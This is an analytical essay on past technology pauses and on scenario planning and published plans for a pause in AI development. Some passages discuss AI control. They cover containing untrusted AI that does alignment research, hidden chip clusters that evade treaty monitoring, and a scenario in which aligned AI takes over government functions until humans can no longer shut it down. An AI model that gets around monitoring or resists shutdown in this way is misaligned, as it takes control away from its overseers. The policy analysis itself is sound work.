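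The US government called a second pause in October 2014, after its own laboratories mishandled samples of anthrax, flu and smallpox. It stopped new funding for experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and asked current grant holders to pause voluntarily. The pause would last until the government completed a broad review and adopted a new policy. NIH later made exceptions for several projects, including some on MERS.

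The government used the pause to gather evidence. An expert board advised it, the National Academies held two public meetings, and NIH commissioned a company, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits of the experiments. Its report, finished in 2016, ran to more than a thousand pages. The board concluded that only a small subset of the experiments posed enough risk to need extra oversight. This process was more orderly than the preparation for Asilomar, where scientists had to decide with very little data.

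In January 2017 the White House published guidance on reviewing such research, which allowed an agency to lift the pause once it had adopted a suitable review process. NIH's parent department did not do so until December. According to Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, funding could then resume, provided that a department-level panel first weighed the risks and benefits of the most dangerous experiments. The pause, which began with no fixed end date, had lasted a little over three years.

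The pause ended because officials had created a procedure. They had not shown that the research was safe, and the stated condition for ending the pause did not require them to. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in the years that followed. That might mean that very few dangerous experiments took place or that officials defined the category too narrowly, and the number alone is not enough to tell which. According to Reason, critics have long argued that the successive policies failed to restrict the most dangerous work.

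The argument grew much fiercer after COVID-19. In 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy, which universities spent a year preparing to follow. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Donald Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the policy, which wasted much of that preparation. The order also began a third pause. The University of Maine told its researchers that NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function work in certain foreign countries and suspend all other funding for such work at least until a new policy was in place.

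Officials had 120 days to write the *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026) but took more than fourteen months, publishing it in July 2026. The policy bans all federal funding for "dangerous" research, defined as research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an organism spread more easily or infect new hosts, if the consequences for society could be severe. An agency may fund "potential" dangerous research, which *could* lead to one of these outcomes, after a single independent body has reviewed the proposal and recommended it, normally within 90 days. Researchers must show how they would change the experiment to keep it from becoming dangerous research.

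The third pause, unlike the second, ends in a permanent ban on part of the field. The same experiment could be eligible for funding or banned, depending on how reviewers distinguish a "substantial risk" of an outcome from the mere potential for it.

For projects already on hold, the condition for ending the pause is again administrative. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, keeps every project NIH had flagged on hold until the agencies have issued guidance and set up the review body. NIH counts from 20 July and gives 90 days for the body (18 October) and 120 for the guidance (17 November). The United States Government policy gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance in its opening section but 120 in a later one, so on one reading the suspension could last until mid-January 2027. Universities have 180 days to set up their own review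 committees and procedures, and they can't submit a potentially dangerous proposal until the procedures exist. A researcher with a new project could therefore still be waiting after the suspension has formally ended.

The suspension can end without proof that anything is safer, and an agency can prolong it by being late. The policy avoids one mistake of 1976 by requiring a review at least every four years. But like the early DNA guidelines, it has the weakness of controlling federal money rather than research itself. Institutions without federal funding are only strongly encouraged to apply similar rules, and the policy acknowledges that stopping all such research would need a new law.

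Specialists also disagree about whether the new rules go too far. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) quotes infectious-disease and biosafety experts who worry that a ban on carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The government lifted the 2014 pause without settling which experiments are worth doing, and the dispute continues after twelve years, four administrations and a thousand-page risk assessment. A later government could revisit the policy by executive order.

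### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

The European Union stopped approving new genetically modified (GM) crops after October 1998, but it never formally decided to do so. Companies needed EU authorisation to sell a GM crop, and national governments voted on each application. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would try to suspend new authorisations until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the supply chain. Seven other governments also called for a more cautious approach. This opposition was enough to block approvals, although the law still required officials to process applications.

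The five ministers' condition was unusually easy to check, because the EU either had the rules they wanted or did not, and nobody had to show that GM crops were safe. The ministers were partly concerned that shoppers could not tell which foods contained GM ingredients, and a labelling law could deal with that directly.

The EU took about four years to prepare for the end of its moratorium on GM approvals. It adopted a stricter law on releasing GM organisms in 2001, but approvals did not resume because ministers still wanted labelling and traceability. Two regulations followed in 2003 and applied from April 2004. They required a label on food with more than 0.9% GM material in any ingredient, even if it was there by accident, and made the new European Food Safety Authority responsible for assessing risks. In May 2004 the European Commission approved imports of Bt11, a sweetcorn that makes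 its own insecticide, ending the moratorium.

Member states had not changed their minds, however. They had failed to agree on Bt11, so under EU procedure the Commission could decide by itself. The same thing happened repeatedly with later applications. Many governments still would not vote for the products, even after getting the rules that some of them had asked for.

Meanwhile the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had applied a general moratorium from June 1999 to August 2003 and that this had caused "undue delay" in its approval procedures. The EU had argued, among other things, that it needed time to improve its legislation, but the panel did not accept this as a justification. The panel faulted the EU for leaving applications unanswered, and did not decide whether GM crops were safe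 or whether the EU could require approval for them. A government that wants time to write better rules is therefore in a stronger position if it passes an explicit, temporary law than if it leaves applications unanswered, although a WTO panel might still object to the law on other grounds.

After the EU lifted the moratorium, it approved many GM products for import as food and animal feed, but it did not approve another crop for cultivation until 2010. That crop was a potato grown for industrial starch, and a court annulled its approval three years later. In practice, farmers were left with one insect-resistant maize, which the EU had authorised in 1998, before the moratorium began. They grew it mainly in Spain.

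In 2015 the EU changed the law to let national governments ban the cultivation of GM crops for reasons outside the EU's risk assessment, such as land use or the effect on farmers. Seventeen countries soon used this power across their whole territory, and Belgium and the United Kingdom used it for some regions. The compromise came more than a decade after the moratorium ended. It might have come sooner if the labelling rules had not seemed to settle the disagreement, which was only partly about labels.

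### How far the cases can be compared

In three of the cases, the pause ended with a set of rules, and writing them took longer than the people who called the pause probably expected. NIH needed sixteen months after Asilomar. The American government needed three years for its 2017 framework, and officials overran the 120-day limit of 2025 by more than ten months. The EU went more than five years between approvals. Drafting possible rules before a pause is therefore one of the more useful preparations people could make. It would also help to include a procedure for changing the rules, since the first DNA guidelines lacked one and so went unchanged for two and a half years.

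None of the four pauses ended because someone had shown that the original danger was under control. The participants at Asilomar came closest, but they relied on barriers that many experts believed in and had hardly tested. Nor was any of these pauses lifted because of proof of safety or a scientific consensus, the conditions some campaigners propose for ending a pause in AI.

Four cases can't establish a general rule, though, and these four are not a random sample. They are famous, and participants and officials wrote a lot about them. Pauses that lapsed quietly, or that nobody ever lifted, would be harder to find and might look different. Participants wrote many of the best accounts, and people who helped run a pause have reasons to remember it as either wise or unnecessary.

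The stakes also differed widely. A mistake over GM labelling would have upset consumers and cost companies money, while a mistake with an enhanced flu virus could start a pandemic. A few hundred molecular biologists who knew one another could keep a voluntary promise for seven months. An AI pause would involve rival states, large companies and a lot of money, so the nuclear test moratorium is probably the closest precedent of the four. But a nuclear explosion is far easier to detect than a training run, so when testing resumed in 1961, the other side knew at once.

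| | Recombinant DNA | Nuclear tests | Gain-of-function | GM crops in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What stopped, and who stopped it** | Scientists deferred two types of experiment | The US, USSR and Britain stopped test explosions | The US government stopped funding certain virus experiments (2014), then a wider range (2025) | National governments blocked new approvals |
| **Length** | 7 months for most work | 34 months | 38 months from 2014; the 2025 pause was still in force in July 2026 | About 5½ years |
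| **Stated end condition** | Better evaluation of the hazards, or ways to stop the spread | Yearly renewal if inspections worked and arms control advanced | A new policy; since July 2026, guidance and a review body | Rules on labelling and traceability |
| **Preparation** | An international meeting and a request for an NIH committee | Both sides kept designing weapons; the USSR prepared a test series | Expert advice and a commissioned risk assessment before 2017 | New laws and a food safety authority |
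| **How it ended** | Scientists agreed to resume most work behind barriers | The USSR resumed testing | Officials adopted a review process in 2017 | The Commission approved an import without the member states' agreement |
| **What followed** | Seven years of loosening the rules, and no known harm | More tests, then the 1963 treaty with readiness safeguards | Continuing dispute, a new pause in 2025 and a permanent funding ban on part of the field | Many imports, very little cultivation, and national opt-outs from 2015 |

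## How is a scenario for the time after a pause built?

The peace planners of 1939 had to redirect their studies twice as the war changed course. Scenario writers try to avoid some of this rework by thinking through several outcomes at the start. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a research institute that published five possible futures for AI, says that foresight about technology policy still lacks standard frameworks and that practitioners often settle for whatever helps a decision.

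A planner can build a scenario in a fairly natural order. The planner first fixes the question and the date, and states how the pause began, what it covers and who enforces it. Next, the planner lists the main uncertainties, writes a branch for each way they could turn out, and identifies signposts that would show which branch is coming about. Finally, the planner tests possible policies against every branch, keeps those that do well in most of them, and sets a date for revising the whole exercise.

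### The question and the starting point

A useful scenario question names a decision, the people who will make it and a date. For example, planners could ask what two governments should require before raising a limit on training compute in the fifth year of a pause. "What happens after a pause?" is too vague to test any policy. The date matters because, as Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993) point out in *Assumption-Based Planning*, every assumption behind a plan is open to failure without a time limit.

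The starting point matters just as much, as a workshop in May 2023 shows. The forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, whose open letter had recently called for a six-month pause, brought together about twenty forecasters and subject experts for two days. The organisers had sketched four versions of the world in 2030, which differed in how fast AI took off and how much companies and countries cooperated. In one, an international body controls the only superintelligence. In two others, AI ruins or kills humanity. In the fourth, "The Pause Perdures", society decides to keep AI at roughly the level of GPT-5.

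The participants assigned to the pause wrote a story of how it came about, in which OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 terrorists use a similar model to blackmail politicians in several countries, and the scandal leads the United States to press for a treaty against training runs above about 10²⁸ operations. (MIRI's draft treaty sets its cap ten thousand times lower, so it describes a very different pause.) Export controls have kept China at least five years behind, without a model as good as GPT-4. China resists the treaty at first but joins because its access to AI chips depends on joining.

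The group was almost exactly right about GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but badly wrong about China, where DeepSeek had published a model well beyond GPT-4 by January of that year. The mistake about China matters more to the scenario, because in the story China joins the treaty from a position of weakness. A country with capable models of its own would probably want something better in return, and could leave more easily. The story also ends soon after the treaty takes effect, which is about where planning for the time after a pause has to start, so it doesn't describe how anyone might later change the limit.

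### Choosing the uncertainties

Planners next list the factors that could change the course of events and would change somebody's decision. CFG's team, which worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, cut its list from 25 factors to nine, mostly by dropping those that affect events through other factors. For instance, it dropped a public backlash, defined as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress, because a backlash mainly makes other events more likely, such as a treaty. It kept the treaty, defined as a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, to restrict AI above some threshold.

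CFG treated each of the nine factors as a yes-or-no question, which gives 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten kinds of future. These became five scenarios with two endings each. To make the scenarios easier to navigate, CFG presents them in the published study using only two variables: whether AI research speeds itself up or progress is gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

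Discarding combinations is risky because readers don't see what was left out. CFG left out futures in which powerful open models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It did so because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because it considered such futures unlikely. The choice is defensible, but it makes the set of scenarios more pessimistic than the team's own beliefs.

CFG also ruled out a combination that its definitions seem to allow, in which a single developer leads all its competitors by at least a year and the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. CFG assumes that both can't be true without an international agreement. Taken literally, however, the definitions would both be met if a Chinese company led by a year, and a European or American government might want to plan for that.

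Outside reviewers corrected some of the team's other assumptions. About twenty people from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and CFG excluded anyone with direct ties to industry. The team had at first assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Reviewers thought a long, tense stand-off was also possible, and the published scenario has an ending for each.

CFG's Diplomacy scenario includes a pause, with development slowing after a major AI incident. In the ending "Licensed Utopia", progress continues on a cautious, controlled path. In "Unstable Pause", competition drives developers to scale up again, and the results may resemble CFG's arms-race or takeoff scenarios. Both endings follow the same incident, which shows how much depends on what governments do afterward.

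### Several branches or one recommended path

*AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, describes one main path in great detail. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it has six authors, and the group spent most of its time on it for a year. In the scenario, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, the United States has extra foresight and makes only good choices, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart it when they have reason to. The authors therefore had to argue that China would plausibly accept a deal, but they could assume an American president wise enough to propose one.

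In AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work, the group says that rival proposals stay abstract so that they fit many possible futures. But a plan is more likely to contain hidden difficulties or contradictions if nobody has worked through it concretely even once. Writing a detailed scenario helps expose these problems. For example, someone who writes that "the signatories resume training once it is safe" also has to specify who checked, what they found and why the other government believed them. Kokotajlo discussed this approach, "scenario scrutiny", on a podcast for Lawfare.

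A single scenario that assumes America acts wisely can't show what happens when American leaders choose badly, which any real government would need to know. CFG's branching scenarios cover more ways for things to go wrong, but in less detail and without recommending a course. For the time after a pause, planners could use branches to find the futures that matter most, then write each of those out step by step. Kokotajlo and Lifland were among CFG's reviewers, so the two projects are less independent than they look.

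Nobody has yet worked out a proper scenario for a long halt. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a list of scenarios it would like to see, including a detailed "Plan S" in which all frontier progress stops for at least a few years. Its variants would differ in what allows work to resume, such as progress in alignment, reliable lie detectors, uploaded human minds or enhanced human intelligence. The group said that nobody had publicly worked through any competing plan in nearly as much depth as its own Plan A. It would also welcome versions of Plan A with different assumptions. One would limit computing power more tightly, in response to the researcher Tom Davidson, who worries that developers could quickly redirect large amounts of hardware if the rules broke down.

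### Finding the assumptions on which a plan depends

Assumption-based planning is a way to check an existing plan. Researchers at the American policy research institute RAND developed it around the end of the Cold War for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to thirty years ahead. Planners had usually extrapolated current trends to a single most likely future. Dewar and colleagues thought this reasonable in stable times but risky once the Soviet Union had collapsed. They preferred to start with the assumptions behind the current plan, because planners could know what those were.

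The method has five steps:

1. **Find the important assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that underlies a plan. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the claim false.
2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail before the planning date.
3. **Define signposts** that show an assumption becoming more or less secure. They should be unambiguous and hard for an opponent to fake.
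4. **Define shaping actions**, which try to keep an assumption true, or to make it fail if that would be better.
5. **Define hedging actions**, which prepare for the failure of an assumption. To find them, planners imagine that it has already failed and plan again.

Planners need the results of the first two steps before they can attempt the others, which they can then do in any order.

The story behind "The Pause Perdures" assumes that China is too far behind to refuse the treaty. This assumption was important because without it the United States would have needed another way to persuade China, and it was vulnerable because Chinese companies were trying hard to catch up. A suitable signpost would have been a Chinese model that matched the best American model of the year before. Tighter export controls would have been a shaping action. As a hedge, American officials could have drafted a version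 of the treaty that offered China something other than chips.

People often don't notice the assumptions that matter most. When RAND researchers studied a draft of the Army's future doctrine, they and its developers agreed on 23 assumptions, 15 of which the documents stated. Among the examples Dewar and colleagues list, they consider only the unstated ones arguably important. One unstated assumption was that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. A stated one was that the Army would fight alongside other countries' forces, but its operations would hardly change if it had to fight alone.

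Some assumptions go unstated because they are awkward. The Army's planners took for granted that the United States would still have a separate army in fifteen years. An agency created to run an AI pause might be just as reluctant to ask whether it should exist after the pause ends.

In his book *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar calls the assumptions that a plan depends on "load-bearing". In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the participating governments resume scaling in January 2030, once they are confident that nobody can steal their models' weights. The group says the date isn't load-bearing, because the governments could stay paused for longer. It matters more that they can eventually agree on whether theft is possible, because otherwise the pause couldn't end as planned.

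Dewar and colleagues designed assumption-based planning to improve existing plans, not to create new ones, and found it more useful the more mature a plan was. Much writing on what follows an AI pause consists of open questions, with too few decisions for a reader to identify the writer's assumptions. Planners therefore need a first draft, even a poor one, before the method can help much.

### Four futures: an illustration

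In an invented example, the United States, China and their allies halt training runs above 10²⁴ operations in January 2028, after a serious AI incident. Inspectors count chips and visit declared data centres. The governments agree to end the pause once American and Chinese evaluators find that an alignment method works on the most capable models the cap allows. The planners want to know what the governments should do in 2033.

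They choose two uncertainties: are the exit conditions met, and does enforcement hold? Crossing them gives four futures.

If both answers are yes, the governments can begin a **managed lifting** of the cap. The main danger is haste, because companies will want the whole cap removed at once even though nobody has tried the alignment method on anything larger than the cap allows.

If enforcement holds but the alignment research has failed, the result is a **long wait**. Public support may fade without any dramatic event to renew it, while better algorithms allow more capable models under the same cap.

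In a **race with a method**, the evaluators are satisfied but one side has been hiding chips. Developers could build more capable AI with some confidence in its safety, though a government afraid of losing might skip the precautions.

A **race without a method** is the worst of the four, because rivals resume building more powerful systems that nobody knows how to align.

| Future | Signpost | First action |
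|---|---|---|
| **Managed lifting** | Evaluators in each country reproduce the other's results on the same models | Raise the cap tenfold, in declared data centres only, and keep all the inspectors |
| **Long wait** | By January 2031, models have passed fewer than half of the agreed tests, and inspections are running normally | Renew the pause to a new date, lower the cap to offset better algorithms and revise the research programme |
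| **Race with a method** | Evaluators agree that the method works, but inspectors can't account for 3% of chips in two successive counts | Give the method to every developer, including the suspected cheat, and call the governments to talks |
| **Race without a method** | Inspectors can't account for 3% of chips in two successive counts, and models are still failing the tests | Start talks between the two leaders within days, stop chip deliveries and secure all stored model weights |

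The planners then test possible policies against all four futures. They would keep a policy of funding the inspectors for two years beyond the end of the pause, because it looks useful in all four. The inspectors would check each increase in a managed lifting and keep a long wait credible, and in either race they would know better than anyone where the chips were. The planners would drop a policy of stockpiling chips for a quick restart. It is attractive in a managed lifting, but it is pointless in a long wait, and in either race it would give a head start to whoever controlled the warehouse.

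Counting the futures in which a policy does well can mislead, though, because the outcomes don't matter equally. A policy that saved some money in three futures and caused a catastrophe in the fourth would do well in three out of four. Planners should still reject it unless they have very good reason to think the fourth future impossible.

Yes-or-no answers also leave out in-between cases. The evaluators might half agree, or inspectors might lose track of 2% of chips and argue about whether the fault was theirs. The two questions aren't independent, since a government that sees no progress on alignment may become more tempted to cheat. CFG rejected this kind of two-axis framework as too simple for its purposes, though planners like it because four futures are easy to remember and discuss.

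For the testing step, participants at the Metaculus workshop estimated how likely a policy was if a particular event came first, or how likely a bad outcome was with and without a policy. Their median forecast for compute restrictions in the United States by 2025 was 10%, but 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened before then. The organisers defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that led a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express public concern. Such a statement is a usable signpost because anyone can check whether it was made, although some officials express concern readily.

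The teams also estimated a 90% chance that AI agents would improve their own supporting software if language models could freely call themselves through developers' programming interfaces. With restrictions on such calls, the estimate fell to 67%. The teams became most optimistic about this policy and about export controls on models, even though they gave the restrictions only a 7% chance of adoption by 2027. The concern about models calling themselves came from experimental agents such as Auto-GPT, which people in AI safety had been discussing for about a month, so a workshop held at another time might have chosen different priorities.

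This is a good reason to fix a date for revision. The American policy on dangerous virus research requires a review every four years, which would be far too slow for AI. CFG warns that even one or two months of AI progress can substantially change the projected trajectories. Its final review had to account for DeepSeek's release without structured comments from outsiders. In the invented example, the planners might revise their four futures every six months, and also within a few weeks after any signpost appears.

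### Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

The evidence that scenario exercises improve judgement is thin, and some of it is negative. Consultants sell them to businesses as a remedy for overconfidence. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this idea on experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). After working through detailed stories, the experts gave higher probabilities to many of the futures they had imagined, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%.

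Foxes, Tetlock's term for people who draw on many ideas, were more prone to this than hedgehogs, who interpret events through one big theory. The economist Bryan Caplan notes in Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open* that Tetlock's main finding was that foxes predict better, and that the scenario exercises were an exception. This should worry anyone planning for a pause, because planners would most like to recruit open-minded people.

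Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to happen exactly as described. If a scenario has ten steps, and each is 90% likely given the steps before it, the whole scenario has only about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of happening.

The same error could appear in the invented example. Suppose that officials read about the four futures one at a time and estimate their probabilities as 40%, 35%, 25% and 30%. These add up to 130%, but they should add up to 100% because exactly one of the four has to happen. Dividing each number by 1.3 gives roughly 31%, 27%, 19% and 23%, which are consistent but may still be inaccurate.

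Some training in scenarios may help. Tetlock later helped to lead the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting tournament and gave them less than an hour of training a year in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development. In *Better forecasting*, Collins sees limited evidence that teaching people to overcome biases improves their decisions, but regards this training as a rare exception. The scenario course covered assumptions, driving forces, and best and worst cases, but it also taught volunteers to make their probabilities add up to 100%, so its success doesn't show that writing scenarios helps without that check.

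A few of the forecasts from the Metaculus workshop can now be checked. Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require developers to report large training runs by 2026. President Joe Biden ordered this about five months after the workshop, though Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Participants gave a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, which happened about two years early. They also doubted that the United States would restrict compute or models' calls to themselves by 2027, and it has done neither. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience. These few results from one weekend's work can't show whether the method is any good.

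Planners mostly reply that scenarios aren't meant as predictions. CFG decided not to attach likelihoods to its scenarios, so that policymakers would examine each possibility and the decisions leading to it. This avoids publishing inflated numbers, but readers will still form their own impressions of how likely each scenario is, and Tetlock's results suggest that these may be inflated too. Without likelihoods, it is also hard to decide how much to spend on a policy that helps in only one future.

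In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi defends the plan against the complaint that it contains unlikely events by replying that a scenario without any would be even less likely. He is right that the future will contain surprises, but that doesn't make the particular surprises in Plan A more probable, or make it wiser for a government to rely on them.

Dewar and colleagues say that nothing done in the short term can prove a planning method works, and that even following one plan for years wouldn't prove it without a rival plan for comparison. They judge a method by whether planners find it useful, and they count assumption-based planning a success because parts of the Army adopted it. This is a fairly weak test, since people can enjoy an exercise that doesn't improve their judgement.

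Research on how people change their minds gives some support for writing down signposts and responses in advance. In his review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins reports that experts adjusted their beliefs after a surprise by less than their own earlier odds required. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, made about 59% of the required adjustment. Hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea, made only 19%, and in some exercises they moved in the wrong direction. Officials who have spent years defending or opposing a pause could easily explain away missing chips or a failed safety test. That would be harder if they had already agreed in writing what such evidence would mean and what they would do first.

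## What do the published plans do with the time a pause buys?

Nearly everyone who has published a plan for a pause in AI development would use the time to work on alignment, but they disagree about who should do the work. The AI Futures Project would let companies build AI systems as capable as top human experts, then have those systems work on alignment. MIRI, whose researchers drafted the treaty with a cap of 10²⁴ operations, considers that too dangerous, so people would do most of the work during its proposed halt. Other questions depend on this choice, including how long a pause has to last, whether the world should keep adding chips, and whether people should first try to make themselves more intelligent.

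### Plan A, year by year

At the start of *AI 2040*, companies are on course to automate AI research fully by 2030. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese company that sells AI training, summarises what happens next. By 2028 AI is the biggest issue in the American presidential election, and the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget. In 2029 the president proposes international cooperation and China accepts. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that the Chinese government shares some American fears about AI and is also losing the race, so it would gain from an enforced tie.

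During the first year of the deal, companies stop all new training runs. They can keep running their existing models, and each side installs devices in the other's data centres to check for new training. Owners declare their chips, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 "H100-equivalents" (about $100 million worth, in units based on Nvidia's H100 chip). Within a year, governments have accounted for the holdings of every company with more than 0.001% of the world's AI computing power. By then most countries have joined what the members call the Consortium.

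In 2030 the Consortium restarts research under four principles. Members slow down whenever they need more time to be confident of safety. Companies publish almost all their AI research, so that rivals and outside auditors can see how each company trains its advanced models. Dozens of companies in many countries can then catch up with the leaders, which the Consortium wants because it fears a few firms gaining too much power. Finally, members try to keep progress reversible by relying more on larger training runs than on better algorithms. Hamamoto explains that a government can switch off a giant data centre, but nobody can recall an algorithm once it has leaked.

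The United States and China also set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. Existing companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba still train the models and sell access to them, but only in monitored data centres. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the models, some data centres of their own and a share of the wealth, although Alexander describes them as observers without a real vote. The ceiling reaches the level of top human experts in 2035 and stays there for about five years.

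In those five years AI systems do most of the alignment research. Alexander imagines them putting in tens of billions of researcher-years. He admits that people would be relying on untrusted AI to discover how to make AI trustworthy. He hopes that today's alignment techniques would mostly work on systems only somewhat more capable than today's. If they didn't, governments would contain the systems in guarded data centres and observe them constantly. Researchers would start by getting the systems to do honest alignment work, and give them the harder problems once that had succeeded. In the best case, they would replace current models with a more mathematical kind of AI that they could prove things about. By the 2038 chapter, developers have a standard procedure for training an AI to be honest.

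People would also have to decide which values to give an aligned AI and how far it should obey governments. Alexander expects countries either to choose the values of their own systems or to let companies and individuals choose them, and he leaves the AIs to bargain over any conflicts. He covers this long-debated question very briefly and assumes that the bargaining would produce something people could accept.

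In 2040 governments transfer some of their authority to aligned AI. The AI takes over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, so it could refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup. Human leaders keep the "policy layer" of day-to-day decisions. In Hamamoto's account of the chapter, the transfer continues until people could no longer shut everything down. If that is right, human control over policy would last only as long as the AI respected it. The move to superintelligence begins soon afterwards, which Alexander says is for the sake of narrative flow. He would accept waiting until 2100 if the aligned AIs advised it.

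### A slowdown with two stops in it

Journalists have described Plan A in different ways. According to Axios, the group wants to slow everything down. Semafor's *View* calls the plan a temporary pause of a couple of years. ITmedia's Japanese article *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* outlines it more accurately. In its account, developers stop making new models in 2029 and later hold capabilities at the ceiling from 2035 to 2039.

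Plan A contains two pauses. The first covers all new training and lasts about a year. The second is narrower and lets companies keep training, studying and selling models that don't exceed a capability ceiling. Between the two pauses, AI advances to the level of top experts in about five years, which is slow only compared with the pace Plan A predicts otherwise. Capabilities stand still for about six of the eleven years from 2029 to 2040.

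The label "pause" could mislead people deciding whether to support the plan. A campaigner who wants to stop AI from replacing workers might welcome it without knowing that, in the scenario, AI and robots do most of the economy's work by 2035. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers".

### The citizen's dividend

In 2032 the American economy grows by about 50%, compared with the usual 3% or so. AI and robots do about 20% of labour that year, weighted by economic value, and about 85% in 2035. To prevent an industrial arms race, governments confine AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones, cap the number of robots and chips, and charge for permits. The American government pays most of the permit fees to its adult citizens as a dividend.

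Accounts of the dividend differ. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario again in October 2026, gives $45,000 a person in 2032, about $1 million by 2035 and a minimum income of $10 million by 2040, all in 2025 dollars. ITmedia also reports about $1 million for 2035. In his introduction, Alexander says the dividend starts at $25,000 in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. The AI Futures Project has revised the scenario since July, which may explain the difference. None of these sums would buy what it buys today, because automation would make most goods very cheap and land more expensive.

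The dividend's starting figure is at least consistent with the scenario's other numbers. In the scenario, the United States caps its robots at 80 million in 2032, and a permit costs roughly $200,000. If every robot needed a permit at that price, the fees would total $16 trillion, or about $60,000 for each of roughly 270 million adults. But $16 trillion is about half of American economic output in 2025, so the dividend depends on the scenario's growth forecast.

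Foreigners would receive far less than Americans. Hamamoto reports that payments outside the United States would average $1,200 in the year when Americans get $45,000, and $9,000 in the year when they get $1 million. The scenario describes this as a concession to political reality and doesn't claim it is fair. The gap could weaken the deal, since governments abroad would have to keep persuading their citizens to accept less than 3% of what Americans receive.

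Very few people would still have jobs. Hamamoto reports the employment rate falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, give a figure of 8% of Americans by 2036–37. Kokotajlo thinks people's material needs would be more than met, but finds the social effects much harder to predict.

Many readers doubt the growth forecasts. Richard Ngo, who gave critical feedback on drafts of the plan, does not expect AI to spread through the economy so fast. One otherwise sympathetic reviewer guesses 30% to 60% growth a year, still far more than any large economy has achieved. Zvi Mowshowitz replies that slower growth would hardly change the recommendations. He is probably right about the safety rules, but slower growth would matter more for the politics, because the dividend gives voters a reason to accept ten years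 of restrictions. Alexander also argues that voters would choose well because trustworthy AI forecasters would advise them. A government that tried to carry out the plan could not count on having either the dividend or such forecasters.

### Plan S and the MIRI agreement

*AI 2040* also contains a much shorter account of a shutdown, called Plan S. Major countries ban AI research, and it becomes as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists. Progress continues, but at least ten times more slowly than before. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, Kokotajlo says he wrote the alternative plans in less detail and left their endings ambiguous.

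The version of Plan S that Lifland finds most attractive is a long pause with a planned restart, although the name "shutdown" suggests something permanent. Governments would stop increasing AI capabilities for at least three to five years. They would then allow capabilities to increase again, first to the level of top experts and eventually to superintelligence, but much more slowly than in Plan A.

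MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 is closer to a real shutdown. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would prevent superintelligence until people could develop AI without risking catastrophe, which could take decades. Members would restrict the size of training runs and any research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI applications.

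The agreement's limit on chips helps enforce its cap on training. Anyone could keep 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at about 40% of their top speed, these chips perform roughly 6 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations, where monitoring begins, in 18 days, but would need five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴. A small cluster that inspectors never saw could therefore complete a training run that should be monitored, but a forbidden run would take far too long, at least until algorithms improved.

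In a talk about the treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher argues that people might need a lot of time to learn how to align AI. He contrasts this with plans in which American companies race ahead of China and then have only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. How people should use the decades is much less clear. Barnett and Scher suggest a cautious international research project during the halt, but present it as one of many open questions. The draft treaty also defines its prohibitions far more precisely than its conditions for ending.

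### Using a longer halt

The British campaign group ControlAI gave more thought to the order of events in *A Narrow Path* (2024), which proposes preventing superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would first pass laws and set up institutions to stop it from being built, then create an international system stable enough to survive rivalry between countries. People would wait until then to develop powerful AI under human control, using a science of intelligence to predict what a system could do before building it. In Plan A, governments set up the Consortium in about a year and then resume scaling. ControlAI would give institutions much longer to prove themselves, but several governments could also change their minds over twenty years.

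Holly Elmore's questions about Pause World include what people should do if alignment turns out to be impossible. These plans mostly avoid that question. If it is impossible, society would need a permanent limit on AI and a reason to keep respecting it. Plan A can stipulate that alignment becomes a science by 2038, but a real government could not guarantee it.

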